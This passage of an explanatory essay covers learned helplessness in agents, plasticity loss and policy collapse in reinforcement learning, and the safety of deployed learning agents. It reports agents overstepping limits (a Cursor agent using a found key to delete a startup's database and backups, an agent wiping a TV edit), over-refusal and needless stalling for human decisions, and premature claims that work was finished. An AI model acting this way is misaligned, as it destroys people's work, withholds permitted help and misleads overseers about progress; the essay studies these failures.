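Shahid compares the stuck agents to animals with learned helplessness. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each had a "yoked" partner in the second group that received the same shocks but whose panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the yoked dogs failed to learn this, while the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned it as well as those that had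 never been shocked.

*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) attributed the failure to the dogs' lack of control over the earlier shocks. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines an animal as having no control over an outcome when none of its actions changes the outcome's probability. According to the original theory, the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks, so they stopped trying.

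By this definition, Composer was not helpless. Risky edits were more likely to be penalized than questions, and Composer learned to use that difference, more like the dog that had found the working panel. The agents in the self-locking experiments were closer to helpless, since the quality of their questions had little effect on their success. But this was because they didn't use the replies, rather than because the environment didn't respond to their actions.

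Maier and Seligman later reversed their theory, concluding that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and that animals learn when they have control. One reason they doubted the original theory was that the yoked animals stayed passive for only two or three days, which is surprisingly short if they had learned a general lesson. Baratta and colleagues explain that prolonged shock causes passivity by itself, by activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. When animals can control the shock, they learn that they can, and a region at the front of the brain then suppresses the passive response.

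An experiment on rats distinguished between the two theories. Researchers silenced the frontal region while the rats turned a wheel to end their shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. The original theory can't explain this, because these rats never had a chance to learn that their actions were useless.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) repeated the yoked design with pairs of copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy answered A or B twice in a row. All the copies had already learned to answer B and then A. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for this sequence, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 points for starting with B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

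The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 99% of plays. The yoked copies gave it in only 15%, and answered A both times in 58%. This is learned inaction on a very small scale. It is also quite reasonable, because the yoked copies were penalized for answering B and gained nothing by it.

Every copy then learned a new task. The copies with control improved by 3.8 percentage points more than copies that had not learned from any rewards. The yoked copies improved by only 0.6 points more, a difference small enough to be chance. Having control had therefore helped, and lacking it had done little harm. In a second experiment, the two copies in each pair trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy learned the next task faster in all 16 pairs.

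These results fit the revised theory better than the original one, but they only partly resemble the results with dogs. The yoked dogs did much worse than dogs that received no shocks, whereas the yoked copies did no worse than copies without rewards. In the first experiment, the copies with control and their twins also reached the same final performance, so control affected only how fast they learned. Training lasted only 64 updates, and Schulz notes that the evidence comes from small models playing button games.

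*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets out what evidence would justify using psychiatric terms for machines. Researchers should compare the machine with an identical copy that didn't have the experience in question, and rule out other explanations for any difference. For a language model, the most important alternative explanation is that it is imitating text about helpless people. Researchers can test this by describing the experience to a copy that hasn't had it and seeing whether that copy behaves the same way. The results should also fit one theory of the condition in humans better than its rivals, as the results of the experiment on the rats' frontal region did.

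Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies and found that none met all these conditions, though language models did the assessment and no human coder checked it. They classify Schulz's experiment as untested because it didn't include a copy that had only read about the experience. Shahid's agents never learned from text, so they can't be imitating it. But Shahid compared them with agents of other designs, not with identical agents trained without the trap zone. An ordinary agent might fail to find one goal among 400 squares even without punishment along the way.

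For engineers, the cause of the problem matters more than its name, because different causes need different remedies. An agent that has wrongly concluded that its actions are useless needs experience of actions that work. Composer's behavior came from its rewards, so more experience under the same rewards would only have taught it to ask more questions.

### Refusals in language models

Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on people's judgements of the answers. If the judges punish risky answers but not needless refusals, refusing has the same advantage as asking questions under rule A.

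Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, suggests that something like this happens in practice. Lee uses "learned incapacity" to mean a model's tendency to withhold answers in certain areas even though it could give them. The evidence is an 86-turn conversation with an unnamed commercial model. The model readily analysed other companies and institutions, but when Lee asked for a similar analysis of its own provider or that provider's policies, it replied that the function was unavailable or that it couldn't see internal documents.

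This shows that the model refused, but not that training taught it to, because Lee didn't compare the model with a copy from before the training. The provider's standing instructions or a separate filter could produce the same refusals. The model might also be right that it lacked the documents, since much more is public about some companies than about others.

Lee's method further weakens the evidence. Lee selected conversations that contained the refusals of interest, and put the model under pressure by pointing out contradictions and demanding explanations. Several refusals in a conversation can make further ones more likely without any change to the model's weights. The paper also gives equations for the probability of a refusal in terms of "alignment pressure" and "competence", but these are descriptive labels rather than measured quantities. Lee acknowledges much of this and makes no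 claim about what caused the refusals or how common they are.

A better test would ask the model the same questions before and after the training, each in a new conversation and without extra instructions. If the model refused more harmless questions after training, researchers could train another copy with a penalty for needless refusals and see whether it answered those questions.

New conversations are important because, even without training, an agent can become less likely to act. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out research projects by giving written instructions to existing language models. After several failed experiments, the program that assigns the work sometimes stopped and reported that it was waiting for a human decision, although it had everything it needed to continue. This once wasted a whole night of computing time. At other times,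 the system declared a project ready to write up before the main experiments were finished.

Sun and colleagues also call this learned helplessness and attribute it to a lack of motivation. A simpler explanation is that the models were reading a record full of failures and continued it in the most predictable way. Restarting the same project without that record would test this explanation. If it is right, the system would start acting again without any change to its weights.

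## How training can degrade the agent's neural network

If training has damaged an agent's weights, restarting the agent without the old record doesn't help. One kind of damage is loss of plasticity, which leaves the network slow to learn. Another is policy collapse, in which a trained policy's performance falls sharply and doesn't recover with more training. Loss of plasticity often leads to policy collapse, but each can also happen alone.

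### Why reinforcement learning is hard on a network

A network that learns to recognise cats trains on a fixed set of photographs with fixed labels. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed data or labels. Its data come from its own behaviour, so they change whenever its policy does. A robot learning to walk, for example, first collects data mostly about falling over, and later mostly about walking.

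The training targets also change as the network learns. Many agents train a value network to predict future reward, but the correct values are unknown, so the target is usually the reward just received plus the network's own discounted prediction of the next state's value. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a prediction of 5 for the next state, the target is 5.5. If the network later predicts 8 for that state, the target for the same step becomes 8.2.

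*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats each such change as a new learning task that starts from weights fitted to the previous one. The paper proves that if the network has already fitted its earlier episodes as well as it can, the *k*th episode's contribution to the gradient (the signal that tells training how to change each weight) is scaled by 1/*k*. The 1,000th episode therefore provides a very weak signal.

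The proof gives this result only for the last step of an episode, where there is no next state and the target is fixed. At earlier steps, the targets move, which adds a second term that may not shrink. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps all its data. If the agent keeps only the latest million steps, the share of new data stops falling once it has stored that many.

Researchers can measure plasticity by giving a copy of the network something new to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add random offsets to the network's own outputs and train the copy for a fixed number of steps to match the shifted outputs. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial error that this training removes. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

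In 2022, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney linked the problem to networks whose internal features become less varied. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues described it in *Nature* using Slippery Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that runs on ground whose friction changes every 2 million steps. With standard PPO, the agent's performance eventually collapsed. Penalizing large weights prevented this, and the agent did better still when training also continually replaced a few little-used units with new ones.

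### What goes wrong inside the network

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them differs a lot in quality.

**Inactive units.** A typical unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input the agent now meets, the unit always outputs 0 and receives no gradient, so ordinary training on those inputs can't revive it. A unit whose sum is always positive is less harmful because it still learns, but it only passes on a weighted sum, which limits what the network can represent.

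Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026), in *MEAL*, trained pairs of agents to cook soup in ten simulated kitchens, one after another, and then repeated the whole sequence. The share of inactive units was 41% after one pass, 43% after three and 51% after ten. On a scale where 0 means no loss, the performance loss was 0.17 after three passes and 0.20 after ten. Most of the loss therefore came while the share of inactive units had barely changed, and performance fell only slightly further as that share rose. This is only a loose correlation, and it may be loose because the network has units to spare.

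**Falling feature rank.** The outputs of a network's last hidden layer are called features, and the network computes its answer from them. Their rank is roughly the number of features that vary independently, so two that always rise and fall together count as one. A network with low feature rank can draw fewer distinctions, so it would plausibly learn less too.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can fail to learn even when its features have high rank. One of their constructions is essentially a network that receives 100 possible inputs and responds separately to 98 of them but not at all to the other two, so its features have rank 98. The new task requires different answers for just those two. The gradient is zero, so the network never learns the task, however long it trains. A wide enough network with suitable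 random weights would almost certainly remove nearly all the error in one step.

The construction is artificial and concerns supervised learning, and it leaves open whether *low* rank does harm. But it shows that nobody can judge a network's plasticity from its rank without knowing what the network has to learn next. Wu and colleagues name a fall in the rank of a related matrix as one of their two causes. They argue that fresh random weights guarantee full rank in a wide network and reused weights don't, but this doesn't show that the rank drops.

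**Growing weights.** Adam, the most widely used optimiser, changes each weight by an amount that depends little on the weight's size. If the weights have grown tenfold, each step is only a tenth as large relative to them. Weights tend to grow in networks that later fail, and a penalty on large weights helped in Slippery Ant. But the penalty also has another effect, so smaller weights may not be the reason it helped.

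**Unstable updates.** In many robots, the network computes an average action and the agent explores by adding random variation of size σ. PPO learns σ along with the weights, and σ often shrinks as the agent settles on what works. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a shrinking σ makes training unstable. Shifting an arm's average movement by a millimetre hardly changes the probability of any movement when the movements vary by ten centimetres, but it changes the probabilities enormously when they vary by a tenth of a millimetre.

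In these bounds, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpness grows at least in proportion to 1/σ². Sharpness measures how abruptly the gradient changes as the weights move. Simple gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds about 2 divided by the sharpness. If σ falls to a tenth of its old value, the gradient becomes about ten times as large, and the largest safe step size falls to about a hundredth of what it was.

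Grieco and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ to its starting value every 500 rounds of training. The gradient and the sharpness then changed at close to the predicted rates. Because σ jumped while the rest of the network changed slowly, this is evidence that the change in σ caused the changes in both.

They then returned to Slippery Ant, with 100 runs per method. The methods that prevented collapse were also the ones that kept σ from shrinking too far. So they trained standard PPO without the weight penalty, but forced σ to follow the path it had taken with the penalty. The final policies performed as well as those trained with the penalty. If large weights had been the main problem, standard PPO should still have failed.

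The same comparison reversed an earlier ranking by Dohare and colleagues, who had scored agents while the agents were still adding random variation. The methods differ in how much variation they add. With it switched off, the agent that replaced little-used units scored about 20% lower than the one that only penalised large weights.

In another test, Grieco and colleagues let σ shrink as usual but reduced the step size in line with the theorem. The stable updates prevented the collapse but did not restore the agent's ability to adapt. Its reward levelled off a little above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

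An experiment with a real robot arm gave a similar result. After training in simulation, the team locked the arm's first joint and continued training. Resetting σ to 1 once, at the start of this phase, let the agent learn within 100 rounds to reach its targets without the joint. On the physical arm, that policy scored 0.045 over 50 targets, while policies trained without the reset scored about −0.01. The team tested only one trained policy per method on the arm, so the simulation, with 30 runs per method, is the stronger evidence.

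Unstable updates therefore have the best support of the four proposed causes, at least for PPO with this kind of random variation. The loss is also partly a loss of exploration, since σ measures how much the agent still varies its actions rather than the network's health. Grieco and colleagues point out that there is no general consensus on the causes, and that many of the proposed ones have counter-examples.

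### From a small loss to policy collapse

Suppose the ground under the ant robot becomes slipperier and its network is a little slow to adjust. The robot falls more often, so its next batch of data contains more falls and fewer good strides. That batch has less information about running, and updates from it may spoil strides that still worked, which makes the following batch even worse. Unlike in supervised learning, a bad update here also worsens the training data, and a robot that no longer runs collects no examples of running to relearn from.

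In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) ran their own version of Slippery Ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They trained PPO with Adam alone and with each of five methods meant to preserve plasticity, 15 times each. The table gives typical scores, which range from about −2,000 to 8,000.

| Method | What it does to the network | Peak score | Final score |
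|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | Nothing extra | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Shrink & Perturb | Shrinks all weights slightly and adds noise | 7,812 | −341 |
| ReDo | Fully resets units with low output | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| ReGraMa | Fully resets units with small gradients | 6,804 | 4,635 |
| Continual backpropagation | Regularly replaces little-used units | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| Calibrated partial resets | Moves weak units slightly towards fresh weights | 8,380 | 7,494 |

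An agent trained with Adam alone learned to run almost as well as one trained with the best method, but its score later fell to near the lowest possible. The share of inactive units in its network kept rising, and rose faster after 200 to 300 million steps, when its score also declined. That timing fits the feedback loop but doesn't show which change came first.

McCutcheon and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if its score dropped at least 8,000 points below an earlier peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. Only partial resets had no collapses. This threshold favours weaker methods, because a run that peaks at 6,000 has to fall to the minimum score to count. With a threshold of 4,000, partial resets still had no collapses, while Adam and each method that fully resets units collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

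The results depend on the set-up. The agent updated its policy from fairly small batches of data, and larger batches delayed the collapse under Adam. McCutcheon and colleagues chose small batches because robots often have limited memory. They also say their measurements don't fully explain why partial resets work. They measured inactive units, gradients and weights but not σ, which Grieco and colleagues found to be a hidden factor in almost the same task.

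### When the value estimates fail first

An agent can also collapse because its value network learns the wrong values. Suppose state A always leads to state B, there are no rewards, and both true values are 0. The two predictions share weights in such a way that the predicted value of B is always 1.1 times that of A. Each update fits the value of A exactly to its target, which is the discount factor times the predicted value of B. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update therefore multiplies the value of A by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. This also increases the predicted value of B, and with it the next target, so an initial error of 1 grows to about 5,000 after 100 updates.

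Bordne and Biedenkapp studied how often this happens when the agent's observations are noisy. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns values from stored experience, on a simulated walker, quadruped and humanoid. They trained each agent for a million steps, with five runs per setting.

On the quadruped, the standard agent's value estimates exploded under the strongest observation noise, and training never recovered. Most quadruped runs that did no better than random behaviour had also lost nearly all their plasticity. The two failures can be linked, since fitting enormous targets can itself destroy plasticity. But Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that stable value learning matters more than preserving plasticity in such settings, because plasticity loss alone tends to cause a gradual decline.

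They describe runaway values as the main failure in the hardest settings, though the evidence comes from one robot. The humanoid was at least as hard, but its values didn't explode. On the humanoid, all four methods they tested did equally poorly under the strongest noise, and many agents failed with only mild plasticity loss. On the easy walker task, noise raised plasticity, perhaps because it kept the agent from settling too early on a simple way of moving.

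### Forgetting what is dangerous

Learning new things can make a network forget old ones, even when it learns the new things well. Forgetting is nearly the opposite of lost plasticity, because a network that changes easily can also easily overwrite what it has already learned.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) describes how an agent that has learned to avoid disasters can lose this ability as training continues. In its example, a player on a hill earns more the higher up they stand, but falls off if they go too far. The best policy is to climb when low and step back when near the edge. An agent trained with DQN soon learns this, but with further training it ends up walking uphill wherever it is, and falls.

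DQN trains on a store of recent experience. If the store holds a million steps and the agent falls about once every 1,000 steps, the store contains about 1,000 falls. Once the agent stops falling, new experience replaces the old falls, and after another million steps none are left. In all the remaining data, higher is better, and nothing keeps the predicted value low at the edge. Keeping all past experience only slows this down, because the falls become an ever smaller share of the data.

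This is the reverse of the hot stove effect. The agent correctly avoids something bad, but then gets too little data about it and gradually forgets that it is bad.

A bigger penalty for falling doesn't help, because it disappears from the store along with the fall. Lipton and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the chance of a disaster within the next few steps. This network has its own permanent store of dangerous and safe situations and trains on equal numbers of each. The agent multiplies the predicted danger by a constant λ and subtracts the result from its value targets. All the agents with this "fear model" stopped falling off the hill within 14 episodes.

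The extra caution can lower the agent's average reward by only a limited amount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous situations at most a fraction ε of the time, the agent loses at most λε. With λ = 40, as on the hill, and ε = 0.001, that is 0.04. This guarantee assumes an accurate fear model. The results were less clear in more complex games. In Seaquest, for example, the agent scored higher but died about as often. The fear model also needs examples of disasters, just as the network in *There Is No Turning Back* needed examples of broken vases.

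Protecting what an agent has already learned can make it less able to learn new things. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents to deliver soup in a series of kitchens and tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A score of 1 means delivering soup as fast as a perfect cook working alone. With no protection, the agents forgot each kitchen as soon as they left it and averaged 0.05. With EWC, they averaged 1.60 over 10 kitchens but only 0.23 over 100, because the penalties added up until the network could hardly change. A version of EWC that lets old penalties fade scored 1.55 over 10 kitchens and 1.45 over 100.

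### Collapse in language-model agents

Language models that learn to act over many turns, for example by playing a game or repairing a program, also collapse during training. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to choose between slot machines, solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, cross a slippery frozen lake, and shop online. On the slot machines and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Their reasoning was varied early on, but later they repeated the same few phrases. *RAGEN* calls this the "Echo Trap", though it is a state of the policy, not a trap in the environment.

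The warning signs appeared in a similar order in several runs. On the frozen lake with PPO, the spread of rewards between attempts at the same task dropped sharply at update 40, while performance was nearly perfect. The average reward collapsed at update 90, just as the gradient jumped. After such a jump, the policy was unlikely to recover. The model did not collapse in the online shop, where it did well from the start.

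The spread matters because GRPO, a popular method for such training, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average reward. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing about the task from them. If the rewards differ slightly, GRPO divides the differences by their spread, so a trivial difference of 0.1 changes the model as much as a difference of 10 would.

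Training can still change the network when the rewards carry no information, because it usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model and sometimes a bonus for varied output. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by their spread of rewards and measured how strongly the rewards and these other terms affected the update. The effect of the rewards grew with the spread, while the effect of the other terms stayed the same, so the other terms dominated when the spread was close to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, lists the same failure, in which only the penalty still has an effect and the output then collapses. It also warns that a training loss near zero doesn't mean the model has finished learning.

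These forces act regardless of the task, so they can produce reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on it. For example, an agent might find twenty ways to say that it will consider its options carefully, and use the same phrases for every puzzle. *RAGEN-2* calls this "template collapse". The usual check misses it because it measures how varied the outputs are for one task.

A better check is whether a reader can tell from the agent's reasoning which task it was working on. If the reasoning were a pure template, the same for every task, a reader choosing among 64 tasks would be right 1 time in 64. A measure based on this check had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations. Training only on tasks with a large spread of rewards tied the reasoning more closely to the task and improved the results. This supports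 the explanation, though such tasks may also just be better practice.

A rising test score can also hide the problem. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a coding agent whose test score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 while its average number of turns doubled to 76. Over the same period, the number of runs that training filters flagged as degenerate rose from 23 to 194. These included runs in which the agent gave up within three turns without editing anything, and others in which it continued for more than 60 turns and still failed.

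Problems with the training data can also cause collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how an environment will respond, reports that training collapsed quickly after each long conversation was split into several examples with the same opening. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes work that attributes collapse to "void turns", in which the model produces nothing usable after reading unfamiliar output from a tool. Removing conversations with such turns made training more stable.

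The feedback loop in *RAGEN* is the same as in Slippery Ant, since in both cases the policy produces its own training data. In both, a loss of variety can also come before large gradients. But the theorem about σ doesn't directly apply to a language model, because the model chooses from a finite list of tokens and the gradient with respect to its output scores stays bounded however certain it becomes. The time scales also differ, since the *RAGEN* agents collapsed within 200 rounds of collecting data and updating, while the ant's 400 million steps took about 2,000 rounds.

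None of these studies shows that the language models had lost plasticity. *RAGEN* compares the Echo Trap with the decline of models trained on their own output, which is a problem with the data. To test for lost plasticity, researchers could train a collapsed model and the original model on the same new material and compare how fast they learn. If the collapsed model learns as fast as the original, its policy has failed but its network has not lost plasticity.

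### Repairs and what they cost

The most drastic repair is to replace all the weights with fresh random ones at regular intervals and retrain on stored experience. Bordne and Biedenkapp did this every 200,000 steps. Under observation noise, it was the best of their four methods overall, and its advantage grew as the noise increased. After each reset, the agent temporarily loses everything it could do, which is tolerable in a simulator but less so on a robot that has to act in the meantime. An agent that keeps no stored experience would have to relearn everything from new experience.

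Resetting only the weak units preserves more of what the agent has learned, but fully resetting even one unit still causes an abrupt change. Calibrated partial resets are gentler. In Slippery Ant, every 1,000 updates, each unit with a below-average gradient moved 1.5% of the way towards fresh weights. A unit with a gradient 10% above average moved about 0.5%, and one 50% above average hardly moved. If training did not change the weights between resets, 46 resets would halve the contribution of a weak unit's old weights. The method added about 6% to the training time on a simulated humanoid, compared with 15% for continual backpropagation. It also requires choosing the maximum size of a partial reset. If the maximum is too small, the agent gradually stops adapting, and if it is too large, the resets erase useful skills.

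Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to keep their average and spread steady. This helps stop values from growing out of control and units from getting stuck. In the noise experiments, it mainly controlled the growth of values, and the network still lost some plasticity. Combining it with full resets gave worse results than resets alone at every level of observation noise, but better results under strong action noise.

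Regularisation adds a penalty or bonus to the training objective. Penalising large weights takes little computation, but in Slippery Ant the benefit seems to come from keeping σ high. A bonus for randomness or resetting σ can do this directly. A higher σ makes actions more random, which matters if some of them are dangerous. In language models, the same kind of bonus can contribute to templated responses when the rewards carry too little information.

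Sample weighting changes which data the agent learns from. Wu and colleagues let the weight of each stored step fall steadily with age, down to a minimum, to offset the 1/*k* decay. They report better learning with three algorithms. For language models, *RAGEN* kept only the tasks with the largest spread of rewards. On the frozen lake, keeping 75% of them delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. But the model has to attempt every task before the spread can be measured, so the computing time spent on the discarded attempts is wasted.

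Favouring recent data may also make forgetting worse. If the minimum weight is 0.1 and an agent has long avoided the edge of the hill, its old falls count only a tenth as much in training as its latest safe steps.

Reloading an earlier copy of the network can undo a collapse, but the latest copy with a good score may already be degraded. In the frozen lake task, the spread of rewards fell 50 updates before the average reward did, so a copy saved at update 80 would have scored well but might have collapsed again soon after training resumed.

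## What this means for the safety of deployed learning agents

Reloading an earlier copy can repair a damaged network, but it doesn't undo harm the agent caused in the meantime. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues is named for the agent's own destruction, but it holds for any event, including irreversible harm to other people.

Suppose the can-collecting robot regularly passes the top of a staircase and could push a visitor down it. The argument about the useless lever applies unchanged, so a strongly optimal robot can't stop at any finite number of pushes, including zero. Under the theorem's conditions, the injury either happens or becomes inaccessible.

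### Harm can come before or after the agent's own destruction

The theorem doesn't determine which event comes first. The robot might drive into the lift shaft in its first week, after which it can't hurt anyone. It might injure a visitor first and wreck itself a year later. Or it might fill the shaft with concrete, which prevents it from destroying itself but leaves the staircase unchanged. That robot is incapacitated under the definition, yet it is certain to injure someone if it keeps having a real chance to.

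Nobody can count on a dangerous agent disabling itself before it harms someone. Suppose that on each trip a robot has a 1% chance of wrecking itself and a 0.1% chance of injuring someone, and never does both. The chance that it injures someone before wrecking itself is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%. If the owner replaces each wrecked robot with an identical one, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the first ten injures someone before wrecking itself. That chance approaches 100% as the number of robots grows.

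For some agents, the two events are the same. An autopilot that flies into a mountain kills its passengers along with itself.

### Why the theorem doesn't describe today's agents

The theorem depends on a guarantee that the agent will become optimal in every computable environment. No deployed agent has this guarantee, and nobody requires it. Companies train agents to score well on tasks like the ones they expect customers to bring. After release, an agent mostly does what its training made likely, and it has no rule that makes it retry bad-looking actions to check whether they are still bad.

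The individual mechanisms can still operate, depending on how the agent changes after release. The simplest case is a robot controller with fixed weights that reacts only to its latest sensor readings. It learns nothing after release, so it can't develop new bad habits, but it keeps any it learned in training.

Many agents with fixed weights can still take actions they have never taken before, because they choose partly at random. A language model, for example, usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it has computed. If a coding agent has a one-in-a-million chance per session of issuing some destructive command, and customers start a million sessions a day, it will issue that command about once a day on average, even if it never learns anything from those sessions.

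The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Most language-model agents have fixed weights but learn within a conversation. They can still explore by running an unfamiliar command to see what happens, which has real effects on someone's files. They can also draw wrong conclusions from a run of failures, as the research system did when it spent a night waiting for a human decision.

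Stored notes can carry such conclusions into later conversations. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, an agent keeps a record of past attempts, looks up the relevant ones when making a decision, and uses their results to adjust the model's scores for its possible outputs. Because the weights never change, this method can't damage the network further, but in principle it allows a hot stove effect. If a tool failed twice because a server was down, the stored failures could keep the agent from trying it again. Once someone finds those entries, they can easily fix the problem by deleting them. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

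When a developer periodically retrains an agent on live use, as Cursor does with Composer, each version's weights stay fixed while customers use it. Bad habits can still build up from one version to the next, as Composer's drift towards asking questions did. Jackson and colleagues expect customers to leave Composer working in the background for hours and then judge only the finished result. Feedback would then be clearer but less frequent, and customers would have fewer chances to stop a damaging step.

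In full continual learning, the weights change while the agent is working, so there is no separate version to test. Every mechanism can then operate at once, and the agent can also forget its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from customers who object when it refuses a request. Most of these customers have legitimate reasons for their requests, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even when a customer's reasons are bad.

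| How the agent changes after release | Harmful exploration | Learned inaction | Damage to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None, though random choices can still do harm | Only what training left behind | Only what training left behind |
| Learns within a conversation or from stored notes | Possible | Can develop, until someone clears the record | Only what training left behind |
| Company retrains it periodically on live use | Possible, with customers bearing the cost | Can develop over many versions | Can build up, but tests before release may catch it |
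| Weights change continually during use | Possible | Can develop with no new version to prompt a test | Can build up between checks |

Few deployed agents belong in the last row. The Oxford article said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the most advanced models. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike call current models "very weak" continual learners. They count some existing practices as early forms of continual learning, such as when a coding agent keeps lessons from earlier work in files.

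Training language models on new tasks can make them worse at what they could already do. *Learning, Fast and Slow* compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes only the weights, with a method that puts task-specific lessons into the model's instructions and changes the weights less. Models trained the ordinary way forgot more and adapted less well to the next task. This is more direct evidence about plasticity in language models than the collapses in *RAGEN*. But the paper compares two training methods, so it doesn't show how much plasticity either model lost during training.

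If the obstacles to continual learning disappear, safety training will lose a practical advantage. Developers can currently apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, so later training doesn't overwrite it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning eliminates it.

### What broader guarantees would cost

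Designers might want agents that are certain to master any job they are given. The theorem shows that, in the extreme case, such agents have to try everything. Plaut and colleagues observe that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially do the same.

A learning agent has to run fewer experiments if its guarantee covers fewer environments. For example, a maintenance agent might be guaranteed to find the best way of running any company's servers. At some companies, deleting the oldest backups might permanently speed everything up. If the agent can't tell whether it is at such a company without deleting them, it has to try. If engineers give up the guarantee for those companies, they can let the agent leave backups alone everywhere.

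Training the agent in a laboratory, where people can reverse every mistake, postpones the problem. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once deployed, and that models often behave unpredictably in them.

An agent that survives its exploration can still be unsafe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that a near-optimal agent maximises the reward its designers wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. An agent that has learned better can exploit that difference more effectively.

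A Bayes-optimal agent explores less than an asymptotically optimal one. In the discussion under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the paper's co-author agreed that the Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better. But that balance depends on the agent's prior, so he would rather have a trusted person do the exploring.

### Deployed agents that did lasting damage

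*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that a Cursor agent was doing a routine task at the startup PocketOS in April 2026 when it found an access key in the company's code. The agent used the key to delete the live service's production database, along with the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the agent then apologised. The agent had therefore done the harm without losing its own ability to act.

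Neither account gives any sign that learning caused the deletion. Cursor trains Composer on live use, but this agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Neither account describes the agent testing a command to find out its effect, either. The model's original training might have taught it to use any key that helps finish a task, but that is speculation. Investigators could check by rebuilding the situation in a copy of the system and repeatedly running versions of the model from before and after its reinforcement learning.

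Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. Here too, there is no evidence that learning caused the deletion. These are press and blog accounts rather than technical investigations, so they are better evidence that agents can do this kind of damage than of why they do it.

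The agent's access is the more obvious problem in both cases. A deletion is final only if no copy survives, and at PocketOS the agent had access to the backups as well as the database. Resets have the same weakness when the agent can interfere with them.

### When doing nothing is the danger

An agent that stops doing its job can be harder to notice than one that deletes a database. The failure may go undetected for months, and if the agent's job is to guard or operate something, people are in danger for all that time.

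Consider an agent that monitors the pressure in a chemical plant and closes a valve when it gets too high. A real emergency occurs once every 10,000 hours on average. A working agent also closes the valve needlessly about twice a month, and each false alarm stops production and loses the agent a point. An agent that never closes the valve has a perfect score until the first emergency, and it has a 42% chance of getting through a whole year without one.

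The designers might penalise a missed emergency by 1,000 points. In principle, this easily outweighs false alarms, which lose the agent only about 27 points in the average time between emergencies. But if the agent learns from live experience, the penalty has no effect until an emergency happens. With updates every five hours, there are on average 2,000 updates between emergencies, and in all of them closing the valve only loses points. Even an agent that learned about emergencies in a simulator could forget them in that time, as the DQN agent forgot the edge of the hill.

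Deferring to people can be just as dangerous. A needless question from Composer takes a minute of a programmer's time, but if the plant agent asks at three in the morning whether to close the valve and nobody is there to answer, the pressure keeps rising.

Designers often treat stopping as the safe response to doubt, which is usually right for a can-collecting robot but wrong for an agent that is flying an aircraft or keeping a patient's ventilator running. Such an agent needs a fallback that keeps the system stable while a person takes over, and someone has to check after each update that the fallback still works.

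### What operators can monitor

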